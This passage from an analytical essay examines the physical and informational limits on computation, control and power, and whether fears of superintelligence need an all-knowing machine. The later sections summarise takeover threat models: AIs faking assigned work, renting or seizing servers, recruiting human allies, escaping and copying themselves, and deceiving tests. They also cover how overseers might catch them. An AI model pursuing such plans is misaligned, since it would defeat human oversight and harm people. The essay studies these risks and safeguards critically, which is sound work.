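Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. There is a minimum because the lost information must go either into another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at this limit would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The limit applies only to erasure. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation with reversible steps that erase nothing. In practice it would still make errors, and correcting them releases heat.

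Lloyd also calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. A system with energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, and this gives a maximum of

2E/(πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the energy in the kilogram's mass went into computing, the maximum would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a laptop. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting them would take a flow of energy of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with each atomic nucleus storing a bit, Lloyd's estimate is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

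The larger figure is not quite a proven maximum. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a theoretical quantum computer that can carry out any number of steps while passing through only a few clearly different states. He concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. A limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

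Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits storage. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so tiny that it would hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimates that a litre-sized computer of that mass could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

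In a 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He also cited a lower estimate of 10¹⁴. Both are rough because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters to thinking.

| System | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (Bostrom's range) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
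| Fastest current supercomputers | more than 10¹⁸ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | about 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram converted entirely to energy (Lloyd) | about 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

An operation doesn't mean exactly the same thing in each row, and a supercomputer weighs far more than a brain and uses about a million times as much power. But no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 20 powers of ten between the brain and ordinary matter. Landauer's limit is much closer to the brain. If each of the brain's operations erases one bit, a conventional computer on 20 watts could do at most about 70,000 times as many operations as the higher estimate for the brain, though a data center can use far more than 20 watts.

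Physics therefore rules out infinite computation, but it allows vastly more than the human brain performs. Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, though they say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The extra computation would be of little use for brute-force search. In a year, Lloyd's ultimate computer could try every combination of about 193 yes-or-no decisions, compared with about 84 for a current supercomputer. Ordinary planning programs already handle problems with more than a million such decisions because they exploit the structure of the problem.

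## Limits on power, and how far intelligence gives power

Working out what to do is different from being able to do it, so Pinker's argument needs a limit on power as well as on knowledge. Physics sets one, and philosophers have also asked whether unlimited power makes sense even for a being exempt from the laws of physics.

### The paradox of the stone

Can an omnipotent being make a stone that it cannot lift? The philosopher C. Wade Savage examined this puzzle in a 1967 article, which Bosse quotes in an online forum. The argument has four steps:

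1. Either God can make a stone that God cannot lift, or God cannot make one.
2. If God can make it, there is something God cannot lift.
3. If God cannot make it, there is something God cannot make.
4. Either way, God is not omnipotent.

George Mavrodes had replied that step 3 doesn't count against omnipotence, in the sense of the power to bring about any logically possible outcome. He argued that "a stone that an omnipotent being cannot lift" is a contradiction, so being unable to make one is not a lack of power. Savage objected that the phrase is contradictory only if God is omnipotent, which is the point in dispute. Savage's own reply doesn't assume that God is omnipotent. If a being can make stones of any weight and lift stones of any weight, then it can't make a stone it can't lift, but neither of its powers has a limit.

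Harry Frankfurt considered the strongest form of omnipotence, which includes the power to make contradictions true. Descartes believed that God had this power and could have made twice four something other than eight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift and then lift it, though it is doubtful that Descartes' view is coherent.

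The encyclopedia also separates theories on which an omnipotent being can perform any action from theories on which it can bring about any result. The stone is a bigger problem for the theories about actions. A carpenter can make a table that its maker can't lift, but an omnipotent being can't do that, because it can lift anything. The problem disappears if omnipotence concerns results, because an omnipotent being can still bring about the existence of the same table.

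Another argument is that two omnipotent beings could not exist together, a conclusion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts. If one wanted a door open at noon and the other wanted it closed, at least one of them would fail. They might avoid the conflict if they could never disagree, but then neither could do anything the other opposed.

These puzzles aren't needed to show that a machine can't be omnipotent. But the argument about the door also applies to agents with ordinary powers, because what one agent can achieve depends on what other agents are trying to do.

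### Limits on control

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which concerns anyone who tries to keep something steady. Suppose a current pushes a boat to the right by a whole number of metres from 0 to 8, and the pilot can steer 0, 3 or 6 metres to the left. A pilot who always chooses well ends up 0, 1 or 2 metres off course. No pilot can narrow this to two possible errors. Each correction turns only one of the nine drifts into any particular error, so at most three drifts can end in the same error. In general,

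number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

A pilot can overcome this limit with more rudder settings, but not by being cleverer. The law also assumes that different disturbances still have different effects when the response is the same. That assumption fails if the pilot can tie the boat to a dock, because this one response deals with all nine drifts.

Ashby's law is about what a controller can do. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit based on what it can observe. They measure disorder as entropy, in bits. A dial that is equally likely to point to any of eight positions has 3 bits of entropy, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out where it points. Their theorem is

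ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is how much a controller can reduce the entropy by observing the system and then acting once. ΔH(open) is the most it could reduce the entropy without observing, and I is the information it gathers about the system's state. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that one bit of information allows at most one bit of extra reduction.

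Suppose the dial is hidden behind a panel, and you can turn it by any number of positions. However far you turn it, all eight positions remain equally likely, so ΔH(open) is zero. A sensor that shows only whether the dial is at 0 to 3 or at 4 to 7 gives you one bit. You can then turn the dial back by four whenever it is in the upper half, which leaves four equally likely positions, or 2 bits of entropy. If there is a button that resets the dial to 0, you can remove all 3 bits without any sensor.

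Unreliable sensors help less. If a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, a sensor that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits of information about it. The best strategy is to turn the coin over whenever the sensor reads tails, so that it shows heads 90% of the time. This reduces the coin's entropy by exactly the amount of information the sensor gave.

The theorem covers a single action, but a real controller can observe and act again. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a corresponding result for repeated actions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies related ideas to turbulent flow along a wall, using sensors and small motions at the wall to reduce drag. Turbulence, like the double pendulum, is chaotic but controllable.

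Together these results show that intelligence can't replace sensors and a range of possible actions, but not that a machine would have too little of either. Even a system that can only send ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10³⁰ messages to choose from. The theorem also measures disorder rather than importance. For example, a burglar who learns whether a house is empty gains at most one bit, which may be all the information he needs.

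### Opponents who choose at random

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. Suppose you toss your coin fairly instead of choosing a side. If your opponent plays heads with probability p, the probability that the coins match is

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

Even a superintelligence would win only half the time, whatever the value of p. Similarly, if a guard can check only one of two doors each night and tosses a coin to choose, he will catch an intruder half the time, however closely the intruder has studied his habits.

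This protection works only if the intruder can't see the coin. The guard also has to toss a real one, because people who try to choose randomly in their heads tend to fall into patterns. If you play heads 60% of the time, a machine that notices can win 60% of the games. Tossing a coin also helps only when the options are equally good. A chess player who picks moves at random will lose to almost anyone. There is a best possible way to play chess, but it is far too complicated for anyone to have worked out.

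*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess about an engine that exploits its opponents, uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a related tradeoff. If you pick each option with equal probability, nobody can exploit you, but you also can't exploit an opponent who plays rock too often.

### Chess with missing pieces

We can use chess to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without some pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A side without its queen starts with 30 points against 39.

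Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a superintelligent machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. To test this, titotal, a casual player, played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. With equal pieces, titotal had an estimated one chance in 1.3 million of beating it. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. They were about even when it lacked two bishops, and when it lacked a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

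But nobody designed Stockfish to play without a queen. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, have since trained a version to play without one. The table shows some of that version's results against strong players. In fast games each side had a few minutes, and in slow games the humans had at least an hour.

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Score (human–Leela) |
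|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Slow | 4.5–3.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Fast | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | Slow | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | Fast | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, and both had an extra knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the main change between their matches was that the engine switched from an ordinary neural network to one trained for games at odds. In games with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, a speed used in both matches, Leela's share of the points rose from 25% in 6 games to 80% in 10. These samples are small, but Nakamura's results are consistent with them. Kaufman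 reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose even with an extra rook.

Slower games help the humans. Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster, won his match with an hour for each game and 30 extra seconds a move, while Leela replied at once. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes how he won the first two games by locking the pawns together to keep the position closed, a long-standing weakness of chess engines. Which knight Leela played without also mattered. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Leela broke even in the games it started without the king's knight.

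Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on games in which the chess engine Leela started without one of its rooks. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166, well above club level, and 90 minutes each. Leela won 18 of the 31 games and lost 5, while playing up to 12 at once on a home computer. No human won with a move accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. At the same handicap, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in fast games against the world's top players than it did in Jerusalem. Its developers estimate that in slow games an extra rook would give an international master an even match, and an extra knight would do the same for a strong grandmaster.

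An ordinary player would reportedly now have little hope against the new engine, even with an extra queen. In fast games, a person needs to be close to the strength of an international master to break even. titotal's experiment therefore measured how well Stockfish could play without a queen, not how far skill could make up for the missing queen. One player who often loses to the new engine says in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* that facing it "feels like playing chess while tired".

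Some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome, since even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. But the handicap needed to beat a strong player can be much larger than people expect. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a prize challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, finished ahead of Leela.

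An advantage is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes an estimate by the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points near the level of an international master, but perhaps 50 points to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, if people faced a hostile machine, how much their factories and armies helped would depend on how competently people used them.

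The comparison has gaps, most of which titotal points out. Unlike chess players, the sides in a real conflict can act in secret, invent new technology and persuade opponents to change sides, all of which should favor the more intelligent side. But people might start with an advantage far greater than an extra queen, especially if they discovered the machine while it still relied on them for electricity. One reader replied that a deceptive machine would not let anyone discover it at its weakest.

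### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Ernest Davis, who doubted how much a fast Einstein would discover, had earlier argued more generally that people exaggerate what intelligence can do. Davis (2014) reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* and accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". Davis said that in Bostrom's scenarios, the machine can easily outwit eight billion people who don't want it to enslave them.

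Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase in brain size, before humans appeared, had no such effect. Bostrom also suggested that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis replied that it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. Davis also said that speed only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things in ten times as long.

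MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, though there is a great deal they can't do. It also argues that a fast machine is dangerous precisely because it saves time. At a million times human speed, a group of artificial scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. A person who went back a thousand years with modern knowledge and technology might become dominant, and a fast machine could build up a similar lead over us.

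MIRI gets the figure of a million from physics, by comparing brain signals with light and nerve cells with transistors. The comparison shows that such speeds are possible, but it doesn't predict how fast any particular machine will be. The reply also accepts that slow experiments could hold such a machine back, which would make the machine easier for people to monitor.

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. MIRI uses the word for whatever ability lets an agent solve practical problems and shape the future, so more intelligence means more power almost by definition. Davis asks whether improvements engineers know how to make, such as more speed and memory, would increase that ability by as much. His elephant example is a fair warning about brain size, but it is less relevant to machines that, unlike elephants, can already do research.

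The commentator Richard Hanania argues that intelligence has diminishing returns. Returns do diminish in tic-tac-toe and probably in election forecasting, but a small advantage on each decision can still win a contest. In an exchange with Pinker, Hanania also suggested that arguments over IQ may have led people to imagine a single scale that runs from animals through people to machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that people today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more control over their surroundings, because they have more knowledge and better tools. They see AI as another tool, which should make people more powerful too. MIRI's time traveller fits this view quite well, since he has an ordinary brain and gets his advantage from what he knows and carries. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI about whether a machine could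 build up such a lead before people with similar machines caught up, and whether those people would still control their own machines.

### Persuasion as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters in this debate because a machine that can't move things itself might get people to move them. Researchers can also measure persuasion.

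*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to increase their agreement. They were not told which it was. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

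The best-performing humans could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how far the humans moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
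|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Across the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

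Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It had normally written 294 words in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. This suggests that the AI won by making more arguments, not through deep insight into people's minds. Davis may be right that speed only saves time, but the debaters were short of time in a 14-minute conversation.

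The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

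This result counts against the idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, at least in writing. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity is hardly acting against your own interests. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers caution that salespeople, negotiators or someone's own friends might do better than the people they tested. Results might also differ in face-to-face conversation.

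Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Even right after the conversation, 52% of the people who had opposed a proposal still didn't support it, so the AI was far from able to persuade anyone of anything. But a campaign can run many copies of an AI model at once, while the study's canvassers cost £140 an hour each. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. An AI no more persuasive than a good debater could therefore have more influence than any debater, if enough people were willing to talk to it.

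## Whether fears of superintelligence need an all-knowing machine

An AI that runs as thousands of copies could get its way without being smarter than the people it deals with. This possibility conflicts with Pinker's first premise, that the feared machine would have to be all-knowing or all-powerful. We can test the premise against what the best-known writers on the danger assume.

### What each case for danger assumes

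Their cases share three assumptions: that machines would have an advantage over people in the contests that matter, such as hacking, research, persuasion and war; that the machines' goals would conflict with ours; and that the machines would have some means of acting on the world.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the advantage as a set of "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, summarizes them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog, Cold Takes. The machine could design better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan better than anyone, and invent weapons that are cheap to build but strong enough to beat armies. These powers are all measured against people's abilities, so a machine could have all of them and still be unable to predict next month's weather.

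Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He also argues that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to machines with very different goals. Both claims can be disputed, but limits on knowledge and power do little to weaken them.

One part of Bostrom's scenario requires more knowledge. In Karnofsky's summary, the machine never attempts a takeover that people might detect and stop. To be sure of that, it would have to predict what people will notice and how they will react, and chaos and missing data make such forecasts unreliable. Davis therefore had some basis for accusing Bostrom of assuming "virtual omnipotence", although a machine willing to risk being stopped wouldn't need that certainty.

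In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that an AI may gain a decisive advantage by being strongly superior to people on only "one or two dimensions". Speed could be one such dimension. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a chip needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal, it could get through a million signals a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. Like MIRI's higher figure of a million times, this is an estimate of what is possible in principle.

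They compare the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who used relatively small advantages in technology and planning to dominate other groups. The comparison counts against premise 1, because Hernán Cortés was far from all-knowing. It is weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough, because tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés, and other expeditions with similar weapons failed. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528 are known to have survived.

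*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* considers a machine that cares about truth above everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. This argument assumes that the machine would pursue its one goal however much that harmed us. Someone could doubt that real systems would behave this way, but that objection has nothing to do with omniscience.

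Yudkowsky and Soares are less modest about what the machine could do. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes self-copying machines the size of cells that could take over the planet's resources or kill almost everyone at once. They say that this guess "isn't critical" to their argument, and that a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming lead in technology, though it would probably have one. In the book's last scenario, a machine boils the oceans to cool its computers and takes stars apart for fuel. That is close to omnipotence in the weakest sense, the power to do anything that physics allows. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the scenario their best guess, but add that it doesn't matter how close to the physical limits the machine gets.

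Yudkowsky has also written about a literally omniscient and omnipotent machine as a way to test AI designs, not as a prediction, though this may have encouraged the idea that he expects one. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), he asks programmers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the result would be a disaster, then only the program's limited knowledge and power were keeping it safe, and he thinks they should write a different one. Engineers similarly design bridges to hold more weight than they expect traffic to put on them. A critic could fairly object that many useful programs are safe only because they are weak.

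### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky thinks that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and assumes that training it takes far more computation than running it. His figures, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are for a system that arrives around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
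2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years of running time.

If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies at once. If it took four months, the developer would have needed three times as much computing power, enough to run more than 900 million copies.

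According to Karnofsky, several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy could work nearly 8,800, so 300 million copies could work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

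The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the central estimate in Cotra's report, there would be about 30 million copies. At 10¹⁷, the top of Bostrom's range for the human brain, there would be about 300,000, similar to the workforce of a very large company. Karnofsky replies that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his own assumptions do, because training would also take more computation. Kevin Kelly, by contrast, expects on his blog The Technium that cost will limit how well anyone can imitate human thinking in other materials.

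Counting the copies also overstates what they could do, because copies of one system share its blind spots. If one copy can't work out how to solve a problem, a million more may not help. A group of people with different training and experience is more likely to include someone who can.

Karnofsky discusses why the AIs would fight us in other essays. Here he asks the reader to suppose, for now, that they coordinate against humanity, and explains how they might act without bodies. He says they would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where people can't shut them down. They could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and have them rent the servers. Or they could take over a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. If people had cautiously built only a few such AIs, one that escaped would have plenty of spare computing power around the world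 to copy itself onto.

None of this takes more foresight than organized crime or a revolution, but it requires a lot of secrecy. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, you would expect about 300 leaks. Karnofsky accepts that AIs would sometimes get caught causing trouble, but thinks the world would go on using them. The leaks also might not be independent, because identical copies could all keep quiet in the same situations or all give themselves away in the same one.

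### Sorting the scenarios

The table sorts the feared scenarios by how much the limits on knowledge and power weaken them.

| Scenario | What it depends on | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A flawless plan, carried out without a trial | Accurate long-range forecasts of people and events | Much less likely |
| New technology deduced without experiments | Existing data that already contain the answer | Less likely, but it varies by field |
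| Takeover within hours or days | Both of the above, plus very fast manufacturing | Much less likely |
| Gradual loss of control to many capable systems | Their numbers and the jobs people give them | Little change |
| Misuse by people | Great ability in one dangerous field | Little change |
| Disasters caused by mistakes | A powerful system that is fallible | No less likely |

A long plan can fail even when the forecast for each step is good. If a plan has 20 steps and each is 95% likely to go right, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of working. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a similar point from Lawrence (2016), who says that anyone who has tested forecasts of this kind knows how quickly uncertainty accumulates.

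A reader of Heninger and Johnson replied that a good planner wouldn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. It would choose actions that work whatever happens, or watch the results and adjust. This is how people sail boats and run companies, and a machine could probably do it better. But it would have to keep observing and acting, and each action would give people another chance to notice.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept, like Pinker, that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that a clever mind can work on whatever is slowing it down, for example by building a device that works under any of its ten best guesses. Astronomers didn't test general relativity on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, more than three years after Einstein published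 the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. They also point out that engineers design space probes with great care because they can't keep launching new ones to see what works.

These examples are good evidence that thought can replace some experiments, but they come from fields with plenty of relevant data. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit for generations before Einstein explained it, and space probe designers rely on physics that others have tested many times. Even so, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two teams had used different units. A new kind of molecular machine is harder to design without experiments, because its designer needs to know how particular molecules behave when they touch. If nobody has measured this, the answer may not be in any existing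 data.

For the nanotechnology scenario, Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong argument that tiny self-copying factories are possible, because algae are such factories and can double in number in less than a day. They give much less support for their claim about how quickly a machine could invent better ones. They say that designing them is mostly a matter of thinking and that they don't expect the testing to take very long, but their argument about algae is also consistent with testing that takes ten years.

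A very fast takeover would probably also require AI to improve itself quickly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AIs could do this by writing better software, without any new chips. Skeptics object that researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, that experiments use computing power, and that good ideas get harder to find. Forethought concludes that there is a good chance these obstacles wouldn't slow the process until its late stages. Even if that is right, it applies only to software research, and a machine that became brilliant in a week would still have to wait for factories to build things, shipments to arrive and living cells to grow.

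Gradual loss of control doesn't depend on this speed. In the version Karnofsky treats as a reasonable default, people build huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, then let them make decisions for companies and operate vehicles, robots and weapons. Each system could be fallible and no smarter than a good employee. The danger is that people might be unable to take back the jobs they had handed over.

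An article in Understanding AI predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" much like today's, with no single dominant machine. Competition could well protect people from any one AI. Karnofsky answers that competition won't help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with us and are willing to cooperate. He doesn't show that they would be willing. Systems built by rival companies might have conflicting goals, and some might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it.

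A machine can be misused even if its goals don't conflict with its owner's. A system that knows a lot about viruses and nothing about law or poetry could help a terrorist, and a small group with obedient AIs could seize power without the cooperation of ordinary soldiers and officials. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) covers how AI could be catastrophic even if it is aligned, meaning it has the goals its makers intended.

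A fallible system can also do harm by mistake. In 2026, fallible AI agents caused real security breaches during tests. Greater ability might make such mistakes rarer, but it could also make each one worse, because people will give more capable systems more important work.

### Whether safeguards could be enough

Critics can therefore give up premise 1 and still have a good argument. Without an all-powerful machine, the danger comes from particular mechanisms, and people can try to block each of them. Karnofsky's AIs need money, servers and human allies. Governments could require companies that rent out servers to check who their customers are, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous genes, and AI developers could keep records of everything their systems do. Pinker expects a mix of policies and patches of this kind to deal with other risks from AI.

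A machine that makes mistakes can also get caught. If a takeover takes ten steps and people have an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They don't have to be cleverer than the machine to catch it, as long as they understand what they have seen and can still stop it.

The same arithmetic can work against them if there are many attempts. If 100 systems each try something with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Later attempts will be harder, though, if people respond to each failure by fixing the weakness it exposed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doesn't count on them, because in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

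A weakness also doesn't help much unless you can exploit it. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that computers fail to solve but people can, because every move is forced. Stockfish still beats every human because its opponents can't turn an ordinary game into one of those puzzles. Safeguards that rely on an AI's weaknesses have a better chance, since the people who build the AI can choose the conditions in which it works.

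### The limits on checking AI systems

Safeguards depend on people checking that an AI is safe, and this checking has limits too. By Rice's theorem, no general test can certify the behavior of every program, however intelligent the tester or fast the computer.

Rice's theorem does not fully apply to some AI systems. A language model that reads a text of limited length and picks the next word always finishes, so in principle you could test it on every possible text. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and reads 1,000 of them at a time, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, so testing them all is impossible in practice. The theorem applies in full once a system can write and run its own programs with no limit on their length or running time.

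Testing a sample of cases gives weaker assurance. If a system behaves well in a million randomly chosen tests, you can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three cases in a million. That rate would be excellent for most products, but 300 million copies each doing 100 tasks a day could still fail up to 90,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests, which a deceptive system might not.

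A better approach is to write programs that people can check. Suppose an AI manages a company's money and every payment must pass through a separate 20-line program, which blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £1,000. A competent programmer can prove that the small program never lets through more than £1,000 a day, even though nobody can prove much about what the AI will try to do. Such proofs are possible for larger programs too. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The work took roughly 20 person-years.

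An AI could also write a program together with a proof that the program is safe. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but a simple, trusted program can check each step, as Lean does in mathematics. A dishonest AI couldn't get a false proof past a correct checker, however clever it was.

Such proofs cover only what somebody has written down precisely, and "never harm anyone" is much harder to state in code than "never pay out more than £1,000 a day". The proof about payments also doesn't stop the AI from persuading an employee to raise the limit. Nobody knows how to produce a proof like seL4's for everything a large neural network might do, because engineers train such networks instead of writing them line by line.

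An AI's limits help the people who check it. An AI that wants to escape can't always tell a real opportunity from a trap. If half of the apparent opportunities are traps and the AI can't tell which, its first attempt has a 50% chance of failing. People can also copy the AI, rerun it from the same starting point and inspect its internal workings, none of which it can do to them. The AI might respond by waiting for better evidence, which would benefit its overseers for as long as it lasted, but they wouldn't know whether the AI was safe or only waiting.

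### What the limits mean for hopes about AI

If no machine can know or do everything, no machine can solve all our problems. Some of the greatest hopes for AI depend on the same technology as the greatest fears. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 1998 design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. A person with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody knows how to build them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it very likely that a better design exists.

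The need for experiments may weaken hopes for superintelligence more than fears of it. A new treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, often for many years, and doctors can't be confident of that without waiting. But an attacker usually has to work in secret, while people looking for a cure can use hospitals openly, publish their failures and try again.

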